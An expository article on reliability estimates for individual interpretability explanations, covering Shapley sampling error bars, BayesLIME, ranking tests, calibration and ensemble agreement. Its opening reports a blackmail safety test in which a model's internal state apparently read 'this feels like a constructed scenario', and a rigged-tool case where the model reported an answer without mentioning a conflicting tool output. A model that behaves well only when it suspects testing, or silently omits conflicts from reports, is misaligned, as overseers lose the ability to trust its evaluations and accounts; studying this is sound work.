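# Per-instance reliability estimates for interpretability outputs

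## What a reliability estimate for one explanation would say

Interpretability research studies why an AI model gives the outputs it does and what its internal states represent. Its methods produce explanations, which range from scores for the words of an input to English sentences about a model's internal state. Researchers mostly evaluate these methods by their average performance over many inputs. A reliability estimate is instead a number or verdict on how far a reader can trust one particular explanation. Examples include error bars around a score and the probability that a sentence is true.

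A safety test at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows why a reader might want a reliability estimate for a single explanation. The test checks whether a model will resort to blackmail in a simulated setting where it learns that an engineer named Kyle will shut it down and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not resort to blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a suspicion that the scenario was a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) converted the model's internal state into text, and one passage read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

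A reviewer must decide whether to believe that sentence. If it is right, the model's good behavior is weak evidence of how the model acts when it thinks a situation is real. A reviewer who believes the sentence when it is wrong discards a good test result. The reviewer can't check it against the model's actual belief, which is unobservable.

### The kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores each part of the input, such as an entry in a loan application, a word in a review or a pixel in an image, for its influence on the output. Many attribution methods alter parts of the input and record how the output changes, so they don't need access to the model's internals. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which the SHAP family of methods estimates. A feature's Shapley value is the weighted average change in the output when that feature is added to every possible set of the other features.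 Calculating it exactly for *d* features takes 2^*d* queries to the model, or about a million for 20 features (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024, *Selective Explanations*).

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a neural network's activations, which are the vectors of numbers the network computes at each layer and position while it processes an input. Researchers collect activations from cases where they already know the property, such as honest and dishonest statements, and fit the classifier to them. They then apply it to new cases, and the explanation for each case is a single score.

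A circuit is a set of connected internal components that together carry out a computation. An attribution graph is a diagram of this kind of structure for one prompt, showing how internal features influence one another and the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one on a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", which the model had computed while reading the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

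Text descriptions put an activation into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models: one turns an activation into text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. The sentence about a constructed scenario came from an NLA. The training reward depends on how accurately the pair rebuilds the activation, not on whether the text is true. Oracles and NLAs both produce confabulations, specific claims that are false or unsupported.

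### Why a good average leaves the single case open

A method that is right on 800 of 1,000 inputs might be right on 760 of 800 easy inputs (95%) but only 40 of 200 hard ones (20%). A reviewer who trusts its explanations of hard inputs because of the 80% average will be wrong most of the time. Hard inputs are probably also more common among the cases reviewers examine than among all inputs, since odd behavior often prompts a review.

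Real methods can be this uneven. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) asked oracles to name a secret word that had been trained into another model. One oracle was right 40% of the time overall, but 83% of the time when the word was "moon" and 12% when it was "rock". A reviewer who needs the oracle does not know the word, and so cannot use these per-word accuracies to judge its answer.

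Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, found a similar split in LIME, a method that makes random variants of an input and fits a simple linear model to the responses. They ran LIME several times on each input, using 1,000 inputs from each of two datasets, and measured how much the explanations for the same input disagreed. The results formed two peaks, one near zero and one at a clearly positive value. An average over both groups falls between the peaks and describes neither group well.

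### Computation error, stability and faithfulness

"Reliable" can mean at least three things here, and it is easy to measure one of them and report it as another.

Computation error is the gap between what a method returned and what it would return with unlimited computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show it on a restaurant review that a language model had classified as negative. An explainer trained to approximate Shapley values in a single pass missed the phrase "not amazing" and wrongly marked "Better than". A calculation that used more computation marked "not amazing". Both methods were meant to produce the same scores, but the single-pass explainer approximated them poorly in this case.

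Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the random seed or the model changes slightly. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit model that denies a loan to an applicant called Alice. One SHAP run attributes the denial mainly to her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. A second run on the same model and application puts three different features at the top, namely savings, checking account status and credit history. The runs differ because SHAP fills in "absent" features from a random sample of other applicants, and each run draws a new sample. This kind of instability comes partly from computation error, so the two quantities overlap.

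An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually represents or computes. Faithfulness is usually what the reviewer cares about, and neither of the other properties guarantees it.

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) give an example in which exact Shapley values score an irrelevant input highest. Their classifier takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only when the first input is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four inputs are 0, the output is 0. It stays 0 whatever the first input is, as long as the other three remain 0, so Marques-Silva and Huang class the first input as irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.172, while each of the others has a value of −0.120. These values are exact, so more computing power would not change them. Of the 65,534 non-constant functions of four such inputs, 62% have at least one case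 where an irrelevant input outscores a relevant one.

A defender of Shapley values could reasonably reply that the score reflects shifts in the average output, and that fixing the first input at 0 doubles this average over all possible cases, from 3/16 to 3/8. So the dispute is over how to interpret the score. It is wrong here if read as "this input was needed for this output", but correct if read as "fixing this input shifts the expected output".

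The classic evidence that an explanation can be stable without being faithful comes from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced the learned weights of a classifier's layers with random ones and drew the maps again. The maps from one popular method, Guided Backprop, stayed almost the same whichever layer was randomized. A map that stays the same can hardly be describing what the layer had learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed the test, finding that Guided Backprop did as well as plain backpropagation on custom tasks with a modified version of the check. This weakens the case against Guided Backprop, but stability still doesn't establish faithfulness, because a method that returned the same map for every model would pass any stability test.

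Hwang and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in SHAP. One variant replaces the random sample of applicants with a few cluster averages, and its reruns agree with each other much more closely. But on a large credit dataset with a decision tree, its top three features differed substantially from those of a reference run on the full data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for ordinary random sampling. They caution that cluster averages change the quantity being estimated, so the difference may not strictly be error. In this test, the variant still gave a worse estimate of the original quantity, even though its results were more consistent.

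Faithfulness also has more than one test. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common ones:

- Infidelity measures how badly the scores predict the change in output when the input changes.
- Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the highlighted words remain (a small fall is good).
- Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the highlighted words go (a large fall is good).

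They prove that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. For example, suppose a classifier adds 0.6 to a review's "negative" score if the review contains "bland" or "greasy" or both, and 0.3 if it contains "slow". A review with all three words scores 0.9. One explanation highlights "bland" and another highlights "slow". Keeping only "bland" gives a score of 0.6 and keeping only "slow" gives 0.3, so sufficiency favors "bland". Deleting "bland" leaves the score at 0.9 because "greasy" is still there, while deleting "slow" lowers it to 0.6, so comprehensiveness favors "slow". Shanklin and colleagues argue that the intended use of an explanation has to justify the choice of test. If so, an estimate of faithfulness means little unless its author names the test used.

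The reliability of an explanation is separate from the model's confidence in its own answer. Alice's denial was a high-confidence prediction, yet its explanation changed substantially on a rerun. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead treats a model's predictive uncertainty as a fast proxy for the reliability of its explanations. Hwang and colleagues found some support for this, since explanations of uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on their large credit dataset the pattern reversed for several types of model. A likely reason is that confident predictions there had many small, nearly equal scores, which slight noise can reorder. The proxy seems usable only after it has been checked on the particular model and data, and even that check would cover only stability.

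### Scoring the estimates themselves

If each explanation comes with a confidence between 0 and 1, and someone later determines which explanations were right, we can ask two separate questions about the confidence numbers.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out correct. Of the explanations with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) gives the formal version, in which each bin counts in proportion to the cases that land in it:

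ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share correct in bin − mean confidence in bin|

Discrimination is how well the confidence ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct explanation has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) gives 0.5 as the value for no discriminatory ability and 1 for perfect discrimination. According to the same guidance, no particular AUROC makes a score "useful", because the measure ignores the consequences of errors.

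The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A lower score is better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so it is a poor measure of either alone.

A method that is right 40% of the time and always reports 0.4 has an ECE of zero, because every case falls in one bin, where the average confidence and the share correct are both 0.4. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong explanation is a tie. The reviewer learns nothing about the case at hand. Torrielli and colleagues report both measures for this reason. The table compares this method with two other invented ones, each also right 40% of the time.

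| Confidence reported | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Error rate if the reviewer keeps the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 every time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.51 when right, 0.49 when wrong | 0.49 | 1 | 0.24 | 20% |
| 0.7 on half the cases (70% of them right), 0.1 on the other half (10% right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 30% |

The method that reports 0.51 and 0.49 ranks explanations perfectly but is badly calibrated, while the constant method is well calibrated but cannot rank them. Their Brier scores are nearly equal. The first method follows an example in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), which calls calibration and discrimination "fully orthogonal properties". In practice the ranking is more useful, because an analyst with some labeled cases can learn that 0.51 means "right" and 0.49 means "wrong" and relabel the numbers, but cannot get a ranking by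 relabeling a constant.

The last column of the table concerns coverage, the share of cases in which a method gives an answer instead of withholding it. A reviewer need not act on every explanation. Lower coverage should reduce the error rate, but only if confidence tends to be higher for right explanations than for wrong ones. Dropping half the cases of the constant method leaves its error rate at 60%. The method with the perfect ranking could reach zero error at a coverage of at most 40%, since only 40% of its explanations are right.

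Monteiro Paes and colleagues set coverage directly by choosing the fraction of inputs that will receive the explanation that takes less computation. They then use separate calibration data to find the uncertainty threshold that this fraction of inputs falls below. Inputs above the threshold get extra computation, but the same threshold could be used to withhold their explanations instead.

### Where the right explanation is known

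Each of these measures requires knowing whether an explanation was right. For most real models nobody knows this, so researchers use substitutes. A person can outline the bird in a photograph, but if the classifier recognized the bird partly from its background, a faithful explanation marks the background too, and the person's outline is the wrong standard for judging it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls ground truth on real data "fundamentally ill-defined" because models can rely on shortcuts that nobody knows about in advance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) likewise defines the right answer as the features that influence the prediction, even when the model has learned a spurious rule.

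Exact computation is one of them. An analyst runs the exact version of a method and scores the approximate version against it. This tests only for computation error, since the exact answer can itself mislead, as the four-input classifier showed. It is also often infeasible. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor for a single pass over 9,000 loan cases with 10 features. For a dataset with 16 features, their reference was itself approximate.

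Researchers can also plant the answer, as in the secret-word task, where they train a model to know a word that it never writes. They then know exactly what an oracle should find. No one has tested whether models hold what they learn in ordinary training in the same way, or whether confidence in a one-word answer resembles confidence in a long, open-ended description. Researchers also know what to ask about a secret they planted, but the auditor of a real model may not.

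Synthetic data offers control over the input. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* pasted geometric shapes onto busy cartoon backgrounds, so that the shape was the only sensible thing for a classifier to use, but could still only "reasonably assume" that the classifier used it. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that because many different models can fit the same data equally well, answers derived from synthetic data are trustworthy only alongside a handcrafted model, whose workings its designers know. Handcrafted models remove the uncertainty, but nobody needs them explained, and whether an estimate that works on them also works on a large trained network is an open question.

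For text descriptions, checking claims against the input takes less work. If an NLA's description mentions a Korean king and the prompt contains no such king, the claim is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract and judge such claims, and found false ones at a substantial rate. They also note that the check covers only claims about the input text. The sentence in the blackmail case is a claim about what the model thinks, so it can't be checked this way.

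For that sentence, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fell back on a directional check. They changed conditions that should make the model more or less suspicious and counted how often the descriptions mentioned a test. Mentions generally rose and fell as expected. They were more frequent on most evaluations than in ordinary use, where the method flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several differences were within noise. On the blackmail test, however, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written reasoning did, apparently because it sampled only fifty positions from each long response. The researchers advise using the measure to compare sets of transcripts and do not claim that it is calibrated, so the reviewer still has no probability to attach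 to the one sentence.

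## Error bars for sampled feature attributions

LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP compute their scores from a limited number of queries to the model, so each score is an estimate with some random error. An error bar shows how large that error is likely to be, but not how faithful the score is to the model.

### From queries to scores

To explain a model's output on a review, for example, LIME might create random variants that each hide some of the words. It runs the model on every variant, weights each variant by its closeness to the original, and fits a linear model to the weighted outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the feature scores. Another random draw of variants gives a slightly different fit. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), this noise and the number of variants can substantially change which features rank highest.

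Shapley methods switch features on and off. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep their values and values from other cases fill in the rest. With *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = (1/d) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature *i*, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The difference in square brackets is the feature's marginal contribution, which is how much adding it to S changes the output.

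The formula gives the same result as averaging the feature's marginal contribution over every order in which the features could be switched on. Suppose a loan model predicts a default risk of 0.2 given no information about the applicant, 0.5 given only that income is low, 0.6 given only a missed payment, and 0.7 given both. Low income adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.2.

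Twenty features have more than 10¹⁸ orderings, so sampling methods draw a few at random and average each feature's contribution across them. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by the square root of the number of orderings sampled. If a feature's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.3, twelve orderings give a standard error of 0.3/√12, or about 0.087. A score of 0.10 then has a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.27, so the analyst can't tell it from zero.

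To get a 95% interval of ±0.05, the analyst needs (1.96 × 0.3 / 0.05)², or about 139, orderings. Halving the interval would take four times as many. For 20 features, 139 orderings involve fewer than 2,800 sets, compared with about a million for the exact calculation. The number of model queries is higher because each v(S) is an average over the cases that fill in the absent features.

The factor of 1.96 assumes that the errors are normally distributed. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, showed that this holds in large samples, both for sampled orderings and for KernelSHAP, a regression-based method. In a test with four features and 1,000 repetitions, their formula for KernelSHAP's error closely matched the observed spread when 256 or more sets were sampled, though this was an easy case with only 14 different sets to draw. They also found close agreement for sampled orderings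 with ten features.

Many implementations use each ordering together with its reverse. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that a single such pair gives exact Shapley values if features interact at most two at a time. With more complex interactions, one pair can be far off. In one of their examples, a feature with an exact value of 0.60 received a score of 1.48. A single pair also gives no spread from which to calculate an error bar.

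### Error bars and a stopping rule for KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP estimates all the Shapley values at once. It samples sets of features, records v(S) for each, and fits a linear model, weighting the sets so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if the regression included every set. The original method did not include error bars or advice on how many sets to sample.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, supplied both. Their procedure computes several independent estimates from small batches of *m* sets while it builds the full sample of *n* sets. The variance across the small estimates, multiplied by *m*/*n*, approximates the variance of the final one. This assumes that variance falls in proportion to 1/*n*, which they observed in their experiments but could not prove for standard KernelSHAP. Mayer and Wüthrich's result later confirmed it for large samples.

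The stopping rule compares the noise with the spread of the scores. Sampling ends when the largest standard error falls below a fraction *t* of the gap between the highest and lowest scores, with *t* = 0.01 as a typical choice. The same quantities give a forecast of the total number of samples:

N = (1/t²) × (largest per-sample standard deviation / gap between highest and lowest score)²

With a per-sample standard deviation of 0.3, a gap of 0.5 and *t* = 0.01, the forecast is 3,600 samples. In Covert and Lee's tests, the forecasts were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate as samples accumulated. They also found that sampling each set together with its complement cut the number of samples needed by a factor of about nine on average.

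The rule controls error relative to the whole range of scores, so sampling can stop before two features with close scores are distinguishable. In the example above, sampling ends at a standard error of 0.005, which is too large to order two features whose scores differ by 0.004.

More recent work mostly reduces the noise or refines the estimate of it. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) updates a running average of KernelSHAP estimates and keeps a stopping rule based on variance. Sampling error is zero once a method has evaluated every set, but an ordinary bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data with replacement, can still give a nonzero error estimate. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, therefore samples each set at most once and adapts the bootstrap accordingly. In two simulation studies on life-expectancy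 data, the new bootstrap did as well as or better than an existing one designed for this kind of sampling.

For some families of models, sampling is no longer necessary. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) computes Shapley values by numerical integration instead, with a target error of at most 10⁻⁶ in every score, and tests the method on models with 50 to 1,000 features. At that precision, computation error is negligible, so any remaining doubt about the explanation concerns what Shapley values mean.

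### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, obtain an interval for each score from a single run by treating the linear fit as a Bayesian regression. They write the model's output on a variant *z* as

output = φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d + error

Here each *z* is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if absent, and each φ is a score. The error has variance σ²/π(z), where π(z) is the weight that LIME or KernelSHAP gives the variant. The method starts from a prior distribution over the scores and σ², then updates it on the model's outputs. The updated distribution is centered on the scores that LIME or KernelSHAP would return for the same variants. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the score, if the regression's assumptions hold.

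Slack and colleagues show an example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants for predicting rearrest. With 100 variants the intervals overlapped, so no feature was clearly the most important, but with 2,000 variants "Female" stood out.

The method also estimates how many more queries it needs. The analyst chooses a precision *W*, runs a small number *S* of initial variants, and calculates

G = 4s² / (π̄ × (W/1.96)²) − S

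where *s*² is the weighted squared error of the linear fit and π̄ is the average weight of the initial variants. With *S* = 100, *s*² = 0.1, π̄ = 0.5 and *W* = 0.1, the answer is about 207 more queries. Slack and colleagues call *W* the width of the interval, but the algebra makes it the half-width, the distance from the score to either end.

For images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimated number of queries needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision tested, and reached 20,000 at tighter ones. Using the same number of queries for every image would therefore make some explanations much more precise than others.

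Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 variants and checked how often they contained a reference score. BayesLIME's intervals did so in 91.4% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the dataset or image class, and BayesSHAP's in 87.9% to 98.4%. The lowest figure came from COMPAS. These are good results for so few queries, but the reference score came from the same method run with 10,000 variants, so the test measures only computation error.

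Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, introduce EAGLE, which improves on BayesLIME's choice of queries. BayesLIME can favor variants on which its linear model is uncertain, regardless of how close they are to the original input. EAGLE multiplies the uncertainty by closeness. It needed 310 to 390 queries to match the precision that BayesLIME reached with 500. On a German credit dataset, the overlap between the top five features of repeated runs was 0.78 for EAGLE and 0.63 for BayesLIME (1 means identical). On COMPAS, an explanation from 500 queries took about 8 seconds with EAGLE, 15 with BayesLIME and 0.1 with plain LIME.

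Chugh and colleagues measure precision by how much the regression's uncertainty about the scores shrinks. In their equations, this depends on which variants the method queries, how it weights them and how strong the prior is, but not on the model's answers, so it is the same whether the linear fit describes the model well or badly. A stronger prior also improves the measure automatically. Slack and colleagues found that strong priors made BayesLIME's intervals miss the reference score too often or too rarely, so a narrow interval deserves trust only after checking how often such intervals contain the reference score. Chugh and colleagues' main results concern stability and the number of queries, and do not include this check.

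### Testing the order of the features

Readers of an attribution often look only at the top few features. Separate error bars can mislead them about the order of these features, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) test the order directly in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*.

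Their test allows for the fact that the analyst picks the top feature after seeing the scores. When the runner-up is the closest competitor, the difference between the two scores must be more than 1.96 times its standard error at a 5% error rate. Suppose two features have scores of 0.30 and 0.10, each from twelve separately drawn samples with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference is 0.20 and its standard error is about 0.12, a ratio of 1.6, so the test does not confirm that the higher-scoring feature ranks first. About 18 samples per feature should be enough if the estimates hold. If the scores were 0.15 and 0.10, it would take about 277 per feature.

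One version of the procedure tests the first rank, then the second, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The ranks it has confirmed by then are all correct with a probability of at least 95%. Another version checks only whether the top *K* features are the right ones, in any order.

An analyst can't keep sampling until the test succeeds, because repeated testing raises the chance of a false confirmation. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. SPRT-SHAP uses a sequential test that remains valid whenever the analyst stops. StableSHAP discards the samples for two features it could not separate, estimates how many it would need, and draws a fresh set of that size. SPRT-SHAP is more conservative and, within its sampling budget, almost never confirmed the order of the top five features on all the inputs tried.

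The evaluation of the tests used five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. False confirmations stayed within the chosen limit in every setting where the procedures finished. The correct ranking was defined as the one that appeared most often across the runs, so this again tests computation error.

On the German credit data, with a 5% error rate, the test failed to confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the inputs. A typical input had one confirmed rank. An ordinary SHAP chart would have shown a complete ranking for each input.

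### Uncertainty measures that disagree

Another way to measure random error is to run the same method repeatedly and compare the results. There are many ways to compare them, and these can lead to different conclusions. Madaan and colleagues applied seven measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, BayesLIME and CXPlain, a method that trains a second model to produce the scores. The table gives three of these measures for a diabetes dataset with eight features. In every column, lower values mean less uncertainty.

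| Method | Width of confidence interval | Disagreement in overall ranking (Kendall) | Share of features whose rank differs between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.005 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| BayesLIME | 0.012 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| CXPlain | 0.040 | 0.55 | 0 |

CXPlain has the widest intervals but the best result in the last column, partly because interval width depends on the scale of the scores, while rank measures ignore scale. A method whose scores are all small will have narrow intervals even if its ranking changes on every run. The CXPlain figures are also hard to reconcile. If no feature ever changes rank, the Kendall measure should also be zero, so the two columns may come from different runs or settings.

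On a synthetic dataset with 100 features, the interval width for KernelSHAP was about 10⁴⁴, which looks like a numerical failure. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that KernelSHAP's regression has no unique solution when the sampled sets vary too little, a likely cause here given 100 features and a limited sample. An analyst would notice an error bar this large but might miss the problem if they saw only the scores.

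The poor result for BayesLIME conflicts with other evidence. Slack and colleagues found that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were on average 53% more stable than LIME and SHAP when the input changed slightly, while Chugh and colleagues found almost no difference between LIME and BayesLIME across repeated runs. Adding an interval does not make a score more stable, since BayesLIME returns the same scores as LIME when both use the same variants and weights. The differences therefore probably come from the settings and the choice of variants.

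Madaan and colleagues also checked whether important features have more certain scores. The average correlation between a feature's score and its uncertainty was 0.13 on the diabetes data and 0.01 on the synthetic data, so the top-ranked features aren't necessarily the ones with the most certain scores.

### What a narrow interval leaves out

An interval reflects only the randomness that the method varies while computing it. The two SHAP runs on Alice's loan application disagreed because each drew a different sample of other applicants. If each run draws one sample and keeps it fixed, the spread across orderings leaves out the variation between samples. Both runs could then have narrow intervals around conflicting scores.

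More computation also doesn't fix a poor fit between the explanation and the model. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. Adding either word raises the output half the time and lowers it the other half. A linear fit to equally weighted variants therefore gives both words a score of zero, even though together they completely determine the output. More queries only narrow the interval around zero.

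BayesLIME also estimates the error left over after the linear fit, which can reveal this problem. Slack and colleagues prove that as queries increase, the widths of the intervals around the scores shrink to zero, while the leftover error converges to the linear model's misfit. In the two-word example, that error would stay large. A reader who sees only the score intervals would miss the misfit, so the leftover error belongs next to them.

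They also tested whether the leftover error helps pick good explanations. They hid the regions of digit images that BayesLIME or LIME rated most important and asked 31 people to identify the digits. People made errors on 30.7% of images with BayesLIME's regions hidden and 25.7% with LIME's, which suggests that BayesLIME found more informative regions. The difference is modest, and people may not recognize digits by the same features the classifier uses.

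A Shapley value is an average by definition, so it has no linear misfit to report. More samples narrow the interval around that average, whether or not the average is what the reader wants to know. In Marques-Silva and Huang's classifier, an irrelevant input's high score was computed exactly, so its error bar would have zero width.

Another problem is that both families of methods rely on the model's outputs for strange inputs, such as photographs with half their area blacked out. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, tested whether models' class probabilities are calibrated on such inputs. Their calibration error is based on KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and is zero for perfect calibration. For ResNet50, a common image classifier, the error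 reached 0.418 at the worst level of alteration.

The usual remedy for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities. Analysts normally choose the constant using unaltered inputs, which can worsen miscalibration here. For one vision transformer, this scaling raised the maximum error from 0.262 to 0.306.

Decker and colleagues' correction, ReCalX, uses a different constant for each level of alteration. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, give the steps for an earlier version:

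1. Divide the range from 0% to 100% of features altered into ten equal bins.
2. For each bin, make altered copies of labeled validation examples. The experiments used 200 examples with ten copies each.
3. Choose the constant that makes the model's probabilities fit the true labels best in that bin.
4. When generating an explanation, apply the constant for the bin that each altered input falls into.

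ReCalX reduced ResNet50's maximum error from 0.418 to 0.013 and the vision transformer's from 0.262 to 0.008. Across four image classifiers and two ways of altering images, the reduction was between 80% and 97%. On tabular data, the reduction ranged from 7% to 92%, and only one of eight cases was below 58%.

ReCalX also changed which features the explanations ranked highest. On a dataset about electricity prices, Decker and colleagues removed the three top-ranked features and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one, so the features ReCalX ranked highest mattered more for prediction. Explanations of image classifiers also became less sensitive to tiny changes in the input.

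ReCalX does not produce a reliability estimate for a single explanation. Calibration is a property of a group of cases, and no one can measure it on one input. Decker and colleagues do prove a bound on how far miscalibration can distort an individual explanation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference from the explanation of a perfectly calibrated model is at most

2 × (maximum calibration error) + √(8 ln(1/δ))

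At 95% confidence, the second term of the bound alone is about 4.9. Shapley values for a predicted probability lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference is at most 4, and the bound rules out no possible value at that confidence level.

It is also debatable whether a corrected explanation is more faithful. ReCalX doesn't change the order of the classes on any input, and Decker and colleagues prove that it preserves the information in the outputs about the true label. But a Shapley value depends on differences between probabilities, which ReCalX rescales by different amounts at different levels of alteration, so the corrected explanation describes a recalibrated version of the model. This helps someone who wants to know which features carry information about the true label, but an overseer who wants to know why the deployed model gave a particular output may want its actual responses,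 even if they are miscalibrated.

A model's responses to an explanation method's altered inputs can mislead, because a developer can build the model to behave differently on those inputs than on ordinary ones.

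## Agreement between models and between explanation methods

Comparing an explanation with one from a different method can reveal that it is misleading. Gradient methods, for example, score each part of an input by how sensitive the output is to small changes in that part. The simplest gradient method doesn't use altered inputs, as LIME does, so a model built to mislead LIME might not mislead it. The explanations can also come from several models instead of several methods. In both cases, the reliability estimate is how closely the explanations match.

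### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

An ensemble is a set of networks with the same design, trained from different random initial weights. Explaining one prediction with every member gives each feature a range of scores. A Bayesian neural network also gives a range, because its training produces a probability distribution over weights, and each draw from that distribution is a slightly different network with its own explanation. Computing the exact distribution is infeasible for neural networks, so researchers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout, for instance, switches off a random selection of a trained network's units on each pass.

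*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) used percentiles of these scores to produce more cautious or riskier explanations. The 5th percentile of a pixel's scores is high only if at least 95% of the networks score the pixel highly, while the 95th percentile can be high when only about 5% do. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues developed the idea in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021).

To test these maps, Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs, so that only the digit was useful for classification. They then measured the share of each map's positive relevance that fell on the digit. For an ensemble of 100 networks, the share was 94% for the average map, 77% for the 95th percentile and 99.99% for the 5th, although the 5th-percentile map covered little of the digit. With a Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around one network's weights, the share was lower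 for the 5th-percentile map (78%) than for the average map (85%). Near-unanimity was therefore a sign of correctly placed relevance in some settings but not all.

Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Gradient-based Explanations in Neural Networks*, summarize the spread of a feature's scores across an ensemble by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. They found the lowest spread with Guided Backprop and concluded that its explanations had high confidence. But Guided Backprop's maps stay almost the same even when a network's weights are random, so a low spread across an ensemble is expected.

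The study's own quality tests gave mixed results. The insertion test added pixels to a noisy image in order of importance, and the deletion test removed them from the original in the same order. Both tracked the model's score for the class. With ensembles on a dataset of facial expressions, Integrated Gradients did better than Guided Backprop on insertion for all eight expressions, despite its larger spread, but Guided Backprop did better on deletion for six of the eight.

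*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) proposes that, at minimum, the spread of explanations should grow when the model's weights are randomized or the model is trained on shuffled labels. On house-price data, ensembles met both conditions with Guided Backprop and with LIME. Dropout met only one condition with each method. With Flipout, another approximate Bayesian method, the spread fell as more layers were randomized. Passing is weak evidence that the spread can identify a working model's bad explanations, because both tests only check how it responds to a broken model.

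Methods that vary a single trained network, such as dropout and Laplace approximations, probably also understate the spread, because the variants they produce share all of their training. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that language models disagree less in their predictions when they share more of their training before branching off.

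### The Explanation Reliability Score

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, turns agreement between models into a score for one case. The score applies to models that give the same prediction. For an input x and *k* such models, it is the average correlation between their feature rankings:

R(x) = 2 / (k(k−1)) × Σ ρ(φᵢ, φⱼ)

The sum runs over every pair of models, and φᵢ is the list of SHAP values from model *i*. ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Thackshanaramana considers the explanation stable enough to report if the result is above 0.7, and tentative if it is between 0.5 and 0.7, in which case the reader should be told. Below 0.5, no single model's explanation should count as definitive.

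In one example, five models rate a COMPAS defendant as high-risk. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, gives the most weight to prior convictions, while logistic regression, a linear model, gives the most to age. The score across all five models is 0.38, so the case would go to human review.

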